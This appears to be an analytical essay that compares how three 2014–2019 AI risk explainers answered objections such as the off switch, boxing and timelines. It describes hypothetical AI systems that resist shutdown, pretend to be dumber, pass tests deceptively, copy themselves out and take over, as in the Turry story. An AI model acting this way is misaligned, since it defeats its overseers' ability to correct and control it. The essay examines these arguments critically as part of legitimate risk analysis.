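# Which objections general-audience AI risk FAQs answered and which they left out, 2014–2019

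## What were the AI risk explainers of 2014–2019?

An AI risk explainer is a long article or FAQ that introduces readers with no background to the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could do humanity lasting harm. Bloggers, journalists and a few researchers wrote many of them between 2014 and 2019. During that time AI programs learned to beat the world's best Go players, but nobody had built a machine that could do anything like the range of things a person can. The writers were asking people to worry about something that did not exist yet, so they expected objections and spent much of their space answering them. Some readers would think the idea sounded like science fiction, for example, or wonder why nobody would just pull the plug.

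Three of these explainers are the core texts. Tim Urban published "The AI Revolution" in two parts on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, followed with the "Superintelligence FAQ" in September 2016. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, published "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" in December 2018.

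### The shared argument

All three writers make roughly the same case, which comes down to four claims:

1. Machines far more intelligent than any human are possible, and could arrive within decades.
2. However intelligent such a machine is, its goals need not suit people.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that keeps running and gathers resources, so people may end up in its way.
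4. People may be unable to correct a machine that outmatches them, so its makers may get only one try.

The machine in question is a superintelligence, a mind much more capable than any human across nearly all tasks. Urban distinguishes this from thinking faster. He argues that a chimp whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not assemble an intricate model with custom tools after a decade, because it lacks whole kinds of thinking that humans have. He expects a superintelligence to differ from humans in the same way, but by far more. Below superintelligence he places artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as able as a human across the board, and below that the narrow AI of 2015, which could do only specific tasks such as playing chess or planning a driving route.

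For dates, Urban relies on a 2013 survey of hundreds of AI experts at conferences by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median answer gave superintelligence only a 10% chance of following within two years, and 75% within thirty. Urban guesses that the midpoint is twenty years, which produces his own estimate of 2060 for superintelligence. Alexander writes that leading AI scientists on average expect human-level AI as early as 2040, with more capable AI "shortly after". If he means the same survey, as the matching year suggests, "shortly after" overstates its findings. Piper offers no dates. She argues from the falling price of computing power and from the way breakthroughs surprise experts, which is safer than relying on a poll that measures little beyond what conference-goers expect.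 By the estimate she cites, the price of computing power falls tenfold every ten years. As an example of a surprising breakthrough, Leo Szilard had the idea for a nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy.

The passage from human-level to far superhuman AI is called the takeoff. Urban reports that Bostrom calls it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it is over in days or less. Alexander's case for acting early depends on this speed. He invents a scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the average human 100 and Einstein 200, and supposes that computers start at rat level in 2020 and gain two points a year. They then take fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein, which leaves ample time to prepare. Next he redraws the scale on evolutionary grounds. The step from rat-like creatures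 to chimps took about fifty million years and the step from chimps to humans only about five million, so he moves rats to 30, chimps to 60, the average human to 98 and Einstein to 100. At the same two points a year, computers get from the average human to Einstein in one year. Alexander warns in capital letters that he made the numbers up, but the exercise still exposes an assumption that most readers make without noticing, that the distance from a dull person to a brilliant one is large.

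A takeoff could go faster still if the machine worked on AI research. I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, described this loop in 1965, and Piper quotes him on the "intelligence explosion" that would follow. In Alexander's example, an AI makes forty breakthroughs a year, or one every nine days, and each speeds it up by about a tenth. The waits then run 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on. Because each wait is a tenth shorter than the last, they add up to a finite total of 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 days, so an AI that starts on 1 January is making breakthroughs every second by about the end of March. This result depends on the speedup staying at a tenth. If each discovery is harder to make than the last, as the doubters in Urban's account expect, the gains may shrink and the explosion may never come. Alexander presents the loop as one more possibility to worry about, and the arithmetic doesn't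 support a much stronger claim.

All of this is alarming only if great intelligence can come without good intentions. Bostrom argues that it can, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. Urban illustrates it by asking readers to imagine a spider that has become far more intelligent than any human but has not gained empathy or humour. Alexander and Piper argue the same point without using the name. The thesis only concerns what is possible, not how likely a bad goal is. To address likelihood, the writers discuss how hard it is to state a goal well. In Alexander's running example, someone orders a superintelligence to cure cancer, and killing everyone by launching every nuclear missile would be a quick and reliable way to bring the number of cancers to zero.

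An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. Alexander and Piper both take the idea from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that machines with very different final goals would tend to share a few instrumental ones, such as staying switched on, resisting changes to their goals and gaining resources. Alexander illustrates it with a machine whose task is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year. It can calculate a trillion digits on its own hardware, or close to two hundred trillion with a supercomputer two hundred times faster. Trying to seize that supercomputer would therefore yield more digits on average even with a 1% chance of success, because 1% of two hundred trillion is two trillion. Controlling every computer on Earth would yield more still. Alexander notes that this reasoning works only for open-ended goals, where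 the machine is to do something as much as possible. A machine asked for only the first hundred digits would have little use for a supercomputer.

The result could be an existential risk, which Urban describes as something that could devastate humanity permanently, usually by extinction. The damage would be permanent because a machine that plans and persuades better than people can also stop them from repairing its goals. Piper reports that researchers compare the problem to a rocket launch, where engineers have to get everything right before they hit "go". Urban adds Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a first superintelligence so far ahead of its rivals that it can rule indefinitely. Takeoff speed also matters. If machines overtook people over fifty years, researchers could catch and fix an early mistake, and Alexander concedes that there would then be little point in planning now.

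Many people in the field rejected the argument. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that those who saw no problem tended to work in AI, and that many prominent researchers thought his views implausible or a distraction from nearer benefits and dilemmas. The argument was still unsettled a decade later. A 2025 book put it more starkly, but a reviewer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, judged the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer considered three questions still open: how hard it is to give a machine the right goals, whether a machine with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

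### The story of Turry

Urban turns the whole argument into a short story. Robotica, a startup with fifteen staff, builds Turry, a simple AI with a mechanical arm that writes the same note on card after card: "We love our customers. ~Robotica". Turry photographs each note, and an automated check compares the photo with thousands of handwriting samples and rates it GOOD or BAD, which helps Turry improve. Its one goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better at it. It improves fast, and one day, when the engineers ask what it needs, it requests a larger library of casual English. The easy way to supply that is to connect Turry to the internet. Company rules forbid this for any self-learning AI, but competitors are close behind and Turry seems harmless, so the team connects it for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth chokes to death.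 Turry was already superintelligent when it went online, and had been hiding it. During that hour it copied itself to outside servers and tricked people into helping it build self-replicating nanobots (microscopic machines), which spread over the planet and released poison gas. Turry then takes the Earth apart for paper, pens and solar panels, and sends out probes to do the same elsewhere. It never hates anyone, but it kills humans because they could have destroyed it or changed its goal, and because their atoms were useful.

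Robotica's engineers program Turry's goal into it, and most of the explainers describe AI in this way. The GOOD and BAD ratings are a sketch of training, in which engineers use feedback on examples or rewards to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its behaviour scores well. Urban gives Turry both a programmed goal and training, but explains the catastrophe by the goal alone. Robotica's internet rule is a weak form of boxing, which means keeping an AI isolated from the internet and the outside world. The plot does not involve misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, because the engineers mean well and are trying to sell junk mail.

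### The core texts and their common source

Urban wrote by far the longest of the three. His second part runs to roughly 15,000 words, with charts, jokes and boxed digressions on nanotechnology and alien life. He writes for people who have never thought about the subject, and he presents himself as having been one of them, unable to see why anyone would build a robot capable of harm. He says he wants to move readers out of what he calls the "I Like to Think About Other Things Camp", even if they only become uncertain. Before introducing Turry, he also spends a long stretch on the hopes of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects AI to help end ageing and death.

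The *Superintelligence FAQ* is about half that length, at some 8,000 words. Alexander groups his questions under six main headings, numbers them down to items such as 2.1.2.1, and phrases many of them as a sceptic would. A reader who doubts one answer often finds the follow-up objection directly beneath it. The form suits people who like to argue, and Alexander hopes to recruit some of them. He closes by describing a field that has a few dozen researchers and a few million dollars, and needs more people to pay attention.

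Piper's article is the shortest, at about 5,000 words in nine questions, and it assumes the least knowledge from readers, starting with "What is AI?" As a reporter, she quotes named critics, including Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Yann LeCun of Facebook, and she takes many of her examples from experiments with real learning systems. One question covers what researchers and governments were then doing about the problem. She discloses that she had donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley AI safety nonprofit that features in the article.

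An author can answer an objection, set it aside, or omit it, and an FAQ makes it easier to see which. Answering an objection means stating it and giving a reason against it, as Piper does with the off switch in her fifth question. Setting it aside means mentioning it but not treating it as the main concern. Urban does this with machine consciousness, concluding in a separate box that it isn't really what matters for assessing the risk. Newcomers have little chance of noticing an omission unless they compare the text with another.

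All three explainers draw on *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in 2014. The book reached readers far beyond philosophy. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, saying that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates also recommended it, as The New Yorker recounts. Alexander calls his explanations "loosely adapted" from the book. Urban recommends it as the most rigorous treatment of the dangers and credits Bostrom with the orthogonality thesis, the speeds of takeoff and the singleton. The plot of Urban's Turry story also follows Bostrom's stages of covert preparation, escape and strike. Piper relies on Bostrom least. She presents him as one figure in a line that starts with Turing and Good, and she quotes a single passage from the book before turning to the sceptics. When Urban and Alexander raise the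 same objections or omit the same subjects, their agreement means less than it seems to, because both were drawing on the same book.

### Texts for comparison

Other explainers from the period help show whether an omission was one author's choice or common in the genre. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, published the short book *Smarter Than Us* in 2014, and Urban lists it among his sources. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a web page contrasting myths about advanced AI with facts. Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen each wrote an essay for general readers on the danger. In 2017 Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, argued the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine best known for its coverage of nuclear weapons. The same year 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, published a profile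 of the problem for people considering working on it.

MIRI had an FAQ before the core texts appeared. A commenter under Alexander's FAQ on the forum LessWrong recalls that MIRI used its introductory material in the 2000s mostly to argue that smarter-than-human AI was possible and important, and that its website in the 2010s was more about technical papers and workshops. If the commenter is right, there was a need for introductory writing that a blogger who was good at explaining things could meet.

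Two collections from the 2020s show what later writers added. AISafety.info, which grew out of a project called Stampy, gathers short answers to many questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published an online Q and A to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its tone is much more urgent than that of the earlier texts. On the page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare their title to the shout of someone who sees a friend raising a vial of poison. Piper's 2018 explainer, by contrast, ended with the advice that people should be doing their homework.

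### Differences between versions

Copies of the core texts differ, which matters when comparing their wording. The LessWrong copy of the *Superintelligence FAQ* includes notes that an editor added years later. At the top, the editor warns that the text predates systems like GPT-4. Under the second question, the editor adds that GPT-4 scores better than 89% of humans on the SAT, the LSAT and the bar exam. This note appears a few lines below Alexander's 2016 sentence saying that no AI in the world can pass a first-grade reading comprehension test.

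Vox probably revised Piper's article after publication, since copies of the text differ. The EA Handbook (2020), a reading list from the effective altruism movement, links to the Vox page at an address that contains the date 21 December 2018. TheWAY, a blog, reposted the full text six days later, and the opening of that copy includes the warning that careless use of advanced AI "could end all life on earth". Another copy of the same paragraph has "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". This changes the meaning, because a civilisation can lose its good future while people and other life survive. The summary by Giving Compass, a site for donors, also has "catastrophic danger" where the blog has "catastrophic threat".

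## Which objections did each explainer answer, set aside or leave out?

Urban, Alexander and Piper mostly answer the same objections. The table lists fifteen that a newcomer might raise. All three writers answer eight of them, and none answers the objections about misuse and jobs.

| Objection | Urban, 2015 | Alexander, 2016 | Piper, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sounds like science fiction | answered | answered | answered |
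| It is too early to worry | answered | answered | answered |
| Progress will be slow, so there will be time | answered | answered | answered |
| One program cannot beat all of humanity | answered | answered | answered |
| We could switch it off | answered | answered | answered |
| We could keep it in a box | answered | answered | answered |
| We could test it first | absent | answered | absent |
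| We could give it rules | answered | answered | absent |
| It would understand what we want | answered | answered | answered |
| Why would it want anything, or wish us harm? | answered | answered | answered |
| No one would build something so dangerous | answered | absent | answered |
| Bad people using it are the real danger | set aside | set aside | set aside |
| It will take people's jobs | set aside | absent | absent |
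| Other problems are worse | answered | absent | answered |
| Why not stop developing it? | answered | absent | absent |

A doubt counts as answered if the author states it in some form and gives a reason against it, even a bad one.

The objection about testing was hard to mark. Urban's Turry hides its abilities from the engineers, and Piper warns that a machine might pretend to be dumber than it is. Either would be a good reason to distrust a test, but neither author considers testing as a safeguard, so neither is marked as answering the objection. By the same standard, Alexander isn't marked as answering the objection that nobody would build something so dangerous. He imagines twenty responsible teams that lock their superintelligences away and a twenty-first that is less careful. That would be a fair reply, but he is arguing about boxing there and never asks whether people would build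 the thing at all. Piper comes closer. She asks whether it isn't a terrible idea to let any AI system onto the internet, and replies that people will keep doing it because many companies and governments are involved and some will be less cautious than others.

Misuse was the other row that was hard to classify. Early in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander's imagined sceptic says that if an enemy government used a superintelligence to invent superweapons, the problem would be the government and not the AI. Alexander accepts this and turns to the AI itself. Much later he worries that a machine that obeyed the CEO of Google perfectly would let the CEO take over the world. But he presents this as a flaw in one proposal for controlling the machine, not as a main danger, so "set aside" still fits. Piper mentions misuse directly only in half a sentence, which notes that Bostrom's institute has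 published research on malicious uses of AI. A stricter reader could classify the objection as absent from her explainer.

Alexander answers all ten of the doubts about timing and about the machine itself, but none of the last five, which concern what people would do with AI or what else they should worry about. Piper skips testing and rules, two of the more technical safeguards, but she compares AI with climate change, which Alexander mentions only as something a superintelligence might solve. Urban, who had the most space, answers the most objections, twelve of the fifteen, and is the only one who explains why people can't simply stop developing AI.

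The marks don't show how much space each reply gets. Alexander gives the most space to when superintelligence might arrive and how quickly, about 2,200 words, or more than a quarter of his FAQ. Urban also devotes much of his first part to the speed of progress, but he covers switching off and boxing an AI in two paragraphs of the second part. Piper's longest reply, about 800 words, explains why a machine with an innocent goal might do harm. She answers the doubt that one program could defeat humanity with little more than the suggestion that it might release a biological weapon.

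Urban is also the only one who presents the objections as his own. On Wait But Why, he lists the doubts he had before he began reading, then answers them. Why would people design robots to do harm? Wouldn't they build in safeguards? Couldn't they cut the power? Why would a robot want to do something bad, or want anything at all? After the Turry story, he adds the questions he expects readers to have by then, including how a machine that wrote notes came to know how to kill everyone. This is a friendly way to argue, because nobody has to feel stupid for doubting. It may also have narrowed the list, since a curious blogger's doubts are not always the ones AI researchers would raise.

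He is less generous when he explains why most people ignore the subject. He says that films have confused them, that they can't believe in a thing until they see it (he compares them to people in 1988 who heard that the internet would change their lives), and that they are busy with daily life. These explanations may be true, but they give no reason to think that people who doubt the danger are wrong.

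### "It sounds like science fiction"

Alexander raises this doubt immediately after defining superintelligence, asking whether people in the real world think about such things. He answers by listing people who do. When Google bought the AI startup DeepMind for $400 million, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an ethics board. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, called superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". Alexander also names Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warned of "species-ending problems".

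That settles the question as Alexander wrote it, but a reader who says "science fiction" usually means that the thing could never happen, and famous people's worries don't show that it could. Legg and Russell are the only professional AI researchers on the list. The names do show that this was no longer a fringe idea, which is probably all Alexander wanted from them so early in the text.

Piper also starts with Hawking and Musk, and imagines her readers asking "Wait, what?" She then says the worry is "rooted in research" and, in the copy on TheWAY, mentions the sceptics two paragraphs later. Her better reply comes further down, where she describes programs that had already found odd ways to meet their targets. For example, researchers who wanted simulated creatures to jump measured how far their feet rose above the ground, and the creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. This is far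 from human extinction, but it did happen, and the idea didn't come from a film.

Urban blames films for the public's reaction to AI risk. He borrows a comparison from James Barrat, who wrote a book on the subject and likened that reaction to how people would take an official warning about vampires from the Centers for Disease Control. Urban then says that no AI will turn evil as machines do in films, and that nobody serious is warning about that. This concession helps his argument more than any list of names, because a reader can go on thinking killer robots are silly and still follow it.

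Urban also argues from history. In the first part of Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), he imagines bringing a man from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill him. A visitor from 1500 would be surprised by 1750 but would survive. For 1750 to be a fatal shock, the visitor would have to come from about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities. Urban calls the amount of progress needed for a fatal shock a Die Progress Unit. It took more than 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years once farming had been invented, and only a couple of centuries after the Industrial Revolution.

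Ray Kurzweil calls this pattern the Law of Accelerating Returns. The Gizmodo version of Urban's text cites his estimate that all the progress of the twentieth century would have taken only twenty years at the pace of the year 2000. The future should therefore sound unbelievable, and a forecast isn't wrong just because it sounds like fiction.

That argument is fair, but it could be used to defend any wild forecast, including false ones. Urban's own post includes an example. In a passage on nanotechnology, he describes "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds, feed on anything made of carbon and consume all life on Earth in three and a half hours. Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined the term, emailed him after publication to say, "People love scare stories, and this one belongs with the zombies". Urban added the email to the post but kept the story in which the AI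 Turry kills everyone with self-replicating nanobots.

### "It is too early to worry"

The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng gave this objection its best-known form. Alexander quotes him comparing worry about superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". (Alexander places Ng at Facebook, but he was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu.) The comparison works because it accepts that the danger could arise. Mars could become overcrowded one day, but nobody lives there yet, and anyone planning for it now would be guessing.

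Alexander's reply begins with "Maybe". He then makes two independent arguments: that human-level AI may come sooner than people expect, and that superintelligence may follow it too quickly for anyone to prepare.

Urban relies on the Müller and Bostrom survey for the date of human-level AI, and Alexander apparently does too. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Half of the respondents gave at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, 25 years after Urban wrote.

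Urban backs this up with a smaller poll that Barrat took at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of the participants, 42% expected AGI by 2030, another 25% by 2050, 20% by 2100 and 10% later, while 2% answered "never". Urban finds the two polls pretty similar. But people who go to a conference on AGI are more likely than most to think that AGI is coming, so the agreement adds little support.

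Urban's date for superintelligence, 2060, has an even weaker basis, because he got it by adding his own guess of twenty years to the 2040 median. Even if the guess were right, two medians don't generally add up to the median of the total. He calls 2060 the experts' median opinion, although nobody had asked them for a date for superintelligence.

The poll is evidence against a confident claim that human-level AI is centuries away. Müller and Bostrom also asked how human-level AI would turn out for humanity, and respondents gave, on average, a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome and a 52% chance of a good or extremely good one. Someone who thinks it is too early to worry has to be much surer than these respondents were that human-level AI is far off. The poll can't support a particular year, though, and Urban himself says the figures are speculative.

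Urban also describes the disagreement behind the numbers. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the psychologist Gary Marcus were among those who thought Kurzweil and his followers vastly underestimated the difficulty. Kurzweil's side compared them to people who saw the small internet of 1985 and expected it to come to nothing. The doubters replied that progress gets harder with each step, and Urban ends the exchange there with "And so on." One of the doubters, the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that there would be no AGI before 2030.

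In a commentary on Urban's posts, Luke Muehlhauser questioned Urban's claim that each advance in narrow AI adds a brick to the road to AGI and superintelligence. Muehlhauser thought that many of the advances, probably most, would be dead ends, because a method can do well at first and then lose out to a different one. He wasn't pessimistic about the pace of progress, though, and noted that Go programs didn't yet beat people reliably but "they will soon". AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

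Piper argues from the technology rather than from a poll. She starts with a fair account of the sceptics' case: programs needed huge amounts of structured data and carefully chosen settings, and self-driving cars were still mediocre after billions of dollars of investment. She replies that many algorithms that had seemed useless worked well once researchers could run them with more computing power. Vision, language and video games had also once been separate fields with different techniques, but by 2018 the same approaches worked on all three. Her argument doesn't give a date, but readers can watch whether the sceptics' list of failures gets shorter, as it should if general methods keep improving with more computing power.

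One reply doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. Alexander ends his FAQ by saying that if superintelligence is centuries away and the research is premature, "little will have been lost", whereas if it is close, the research is vital. Piper reports a similar view from Yann LeCun, a sceptic who thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant but still wanted people to think about precautions. With only a few dozen researchers in the field, the work took very few resources. The reply assumes that early work would be of some use, which Ng could have disputed by arguing that people who plan for a Martian city before anyone knows how to build one will probably plan for the wrong kind of city.

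### How much warning would there be?

The second half of Alexander's reply is about takeoff. Even a distant superintelligence would be a problem if people had only a year's notice. His two invented scales of intelligence, on which computers gain two points a year, give these dates:

| Level | Points on the slow scale | Year | Points on the compressed scale | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
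| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the "village idiot" | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

Alexander's later dates on the slow scale are all five years too late, because a computer that starts at 10 points and gains two a year reaches 30 in 2030, not 2035. The intervals between those dates are correct, and his argument depends on them. Once machines match Einstein, people have another seventy years before machines far surpass him on the slow scale, but only five on the compressed scale.

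The two futures look identical until 2050, so someone watching computers progress from rat to chimp to "village idiot" intelligence couldn't tell which scale was right. By the time the difference showed, most of the warning time on the compressed scale would be gone. This is the chapter's best point, and it doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

Alexander gives two reasons for preferring the compressed scale. The first is the evolutionary record, on which he based the scale. He adds that getting from an average human to Einstein took no evolution, since ordinary variation between people produces both. The second is the history of Go. In 1997 a program called Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old, though it needed an 11-stone handicap. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Alexander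 adds fifty years to each of these dates for his example of a moderate takeoff, in which machines are duller than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066.

Go is good evidence that the gap between a capable human and the best human can be small for a machine, but it is one game. A single scale for all of intelligence is harder to defend. Piper quotes a saying among AI researchers that what's easy is hard and what's hard is easy. Computers could do enormous calculations long before they could tell whether a picture showed a dog. A machine like that is better than everyone at some tasks and worse than a toddler at others, so it might overtake people at different tasks over many years instead of passing rats, then chimps, then people. That would mean more warning than the compressed scale implies, although the warning might be hard to interpret.

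Alexander argues that faster hardware could produce a fast takeoff, one lasting days or weeks. AlphaGo used about 0.5 petaflops in its match (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), while TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest, could do almost 100. If somebody built a human-level program on AlphaGo's hardware and the Chinese government moved it to TaihuLight, the program might become more intelligent, since larger brains tend to go with greater intelligence between species and between people. Even if it didn't, it would have the same thoughts two hundred times faster. At that speed, an Einstein who made one great discovery every five years would make one about every nine days. Alexander expects the fastest computer of 2026 to be a hundred times faster again, which would cut the interval to a couple of hours.

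This argument is probably weaker than it seems. Only two years later, Piper noted that progress in computing speed had slowed. Discovery also requires more than thinking. Astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test Einstein's theory of gravity by measuring the bending of starlight, and faster thinking would not have shortened the wait. Alexander's last argument, that the machine might work on improving AI, avoids some of this delay because the experiments would run on computers, though they would still take time.

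Alexander expects readers to object that he is extrapolating a trend too far. He replies that trends which look absurd sometimes continue, and offers the world economy as an example. It took a thousand years after AD 1 to double, then five hundred to double again, then about three hundred. Anyone in 1800 who extended the pattern would have predicted a doubling every ten years or so by the early twenty-first century, and Alexander says that this is what happened. Actual growth was slower. The world economy was growing at roughly 3% a year after inflation, which doubles it in about 23 years, while doubling in ten years takes about 7%. The example still supports his reply, because growth had reached a rate that would have seemed absurd in the Middle Ages, but it also shows that a trend can accelerate for centuries and then fall short of what extrapolation predicts.

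The experts in the Müller and Bostrom survey gave only a 10% chance to superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. Bostrom, who helped run the survey and whose book the explainers were following, thought a takeoff of minutes, hours or days most likely, as Urban reports. So the experts who supplied the 2040 date disagreed with him about speed. Still, they thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within thirty years, while Alexander's slow scale allows fifty years just to get from an average human to Einstein.

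Alexander then takes Ng's joke literally. A hundred colonists land on Mars, which has room for 10 billion people. Their number doubles every twenty years, and they decide not to worry until the planet is 75% full. Alexander says they reach that point after 458 years and the limit after 464, but both numbers are too low. Growing from 100 people to 10 billion is a 100-million-fold increase, which takes about 26.6 doublings, or 532 years. The population passes 75% after about 523. The Martians still waste more than five centuries, but they then have a little over eight years to solve the problem instead of six.

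The parable is a good argument against waiting until an exponential problem looks large. It's a weaker answer to Ng, because the Martians can count their population. When their planet is only 1% full, they can work out that they have about 133 years left. Nobody in 2016 could measure machine intelligence in a similar way, so Alexander had to make up his scales.

As of 2026, only the earliest of the survey's three dates has passed. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, so it was no surprise that it hadn't arrived by then. The 2040 date is fourteen years away. Kurzweil expected AGI by 2029, and his bet with Kapor has about three years left.

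## Why not switch it off or keep it in a box?

When people hear about dangerous machines, they probably think first of switching them off and then of locking them up. Alexander concedes that a safely contained superintelligence couldn't do much to resist reprogramming, so his reply to the off-switch objection holds only if his reply to the box objection does.

### The pi machine and the off switch

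In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an imagined sceptic asks whether people could turn off or reprogram the pi machine once it starts trying to take over the world. Alexander answers "No." He argues that the machine would produce two hundred trillion digits if it got the supercomputer it was seeking, but none if somebody turned it off first, so it would work hard to stop them even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

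Alexander doesn't estimate the machine's chance of resisting successfully, but the exact figure hardly matters. By the same calculation that made the supercomputer worth seizing, a 1% chance is worth two trillion expected digits, and even a one-in-a-million chance is worth two hundred million. The machine loses nothing by trying, because it ends up with zero digits whether it complies or resists and fails.

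A machine has less reason to resist being switched off if it has something to lose. Suppose the operators let it calculate its ordinary trillion digits on its own hardware as long as it leaves the supercomputer alone, and promise to shut it down if it resists. Resisting is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above one trillion divided by two hundred trillion, or 0.5%. A machine with a 1% chance would still resist, while one with a 0.1% chance would accept the offer. The offer wouldn't protect against a superintelligence, which would presumably think its chances were good, but a weaker machine with the same goal might behave quite differently.

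Alexander's reply works only if the machine has an open-ended goal, knows about the switch, and has some means of resisting.

The open-ended goal matters less than he suggests, because a machine that only has to find the first hundred digits also fails if someone turns it off after sixty. Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, notes that even a goal like "bring the user coffee" implies avoiding shutdown. After the hundredth digit, the machine loses nothing by stopping, but a goal that seems limited can lack such an end point. In one of Piper's scenarios, a system only has to estimate some number with high confidence, and it takes over the world's computing hardware because more computing increases its confidence.

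The machine also has to know that the switch exists and what it does. Piper gives the example of a chess program that detects someone trying to turn off its computer mid-game and disrupts the attempt if it can. An ordinary chess program of 2018 couldn't have detected this, because it had information only about the board. But it is easy to accept that a superintelligence that understands people well enough to manipulate them would know about the switch.

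Alexander's example also assumes that digits of pi are the machine's only goal. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this exposes a gap in the general argument. Staying switched on may help with almost any single goal, but a system can have many goals, and some, such as respecting what people want, could favour shutting down. The gap is widest in the case that matters most, when the machine's actions would lead to a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals a machine might have. To close the gap, someone has to show that the machine would give human welfare no weight, or too little to matter. The pi example assumes this, though Alexander argues for something like it elsewhere, when he describes how hard it is to write human values into a program.

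Urban says little about motives here and relies on ability. On Wait But Why, he compares people who plan to unplug a superintelligence to a spider that plans to starve a human by withholding its web. The human would find ten thousand other ways to get food that the spider could never conceive of, such as picking an apple off a tree. In the same way, Turry would find another source of power, perhaps by uploading itself to other places with electricity. Urban concludes from his reading that any human attempt to contain a superintelligence is "laughable". The comparison conveys a large gap in intelligence very well, but it is too broad, because it would count equally against every safeguard anyone could propose. Less intelligent animals can also trap more intelligent ones, as spiders sometimes do. And the comparison applies only once the machine is superintelligent, so it doesn't settle whether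 people could have switched it off shortly before then.

### Would anyone know when to press it?

Piper's reply concerns that earlier period. In the copy of her article on TheWAY, she points out that a smart AI could predict that people would want to turn it off if it made them nervous, so it would try hard not to. If they asked about its intentions, it would give whichever answer seemed least likely to get it shut off. A system not competent enough to do this might pretend to be even dumber than it was, so that researchers would give it more time, computing power and training data. By the time anyone wanted to use the switch, the system might have emailed copies of itself elsewhere or hacked into other computers, so shutting off one machine wouldn't help.

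Alexander's machine fights attempts to switch it off, whereas Piper's misleads researchers so that they never try. Piper's story is more believable for a machine that is clever but not all-powerful, since misleading a few researchers takes less power than defeating them. It also explains how a switch could work perfectly and still be useless. Piper doesn't consider that people could shut systems down on a schedule, or whenever they couldn't explain what a system was doing, without waiting to feel alarmed. That would cost money and annoy customers, so whether anyone would do it depends more on the companies than on the technology.

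Alexander considers whether we could catch a machine hiding its aims by testing it while it is still weak. His answer begins "Yes, but it might not work." He imagines a human-level AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and which expects to become superintelligent later. It could try to seize more computers now, but it would probably fail, and its handlers would reprogram it. Or it could calculate quietly, reassure everyone, and take over once it is strong enough. If its chance of success were, for example, 1% now and 50% later, waiting would yield an expected hundred trillion digits and acting now only two trillion. A dangerous machine would therefore pass the test just as a safe one would.

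This requires a machine that can both plan a deception and succeed at it. Some systems would presumably be capable enough to try but not to succeed, and testers could catch those. How many chances testers got would depend on the speed of takeoff. If machines went from human level to superintelligence within days, these systems might be superseded before anyone had tested them.

Alexander's other argument applies even if the AI isn't deceiving anyone. A human-level AI told to cure cancer has no better options than an ordinary person, so it becomes a doctor or goes into pharmaceutical research. It might do this because it understood the request or because it is pretending, or it might switch to something terrible if it had more power. Testers can't tell which is true by watching it do research, and they can't test a weak AI with powers it doesn't have yet. They could fake the opportunity, for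 example by leaving what looks like an unguarded supercomputer within the pi machine's reach. Alexander doesn't discuss this, but it should work for as long as the machine can't tell a fake opportunity from a real one.

### The research on shutdown

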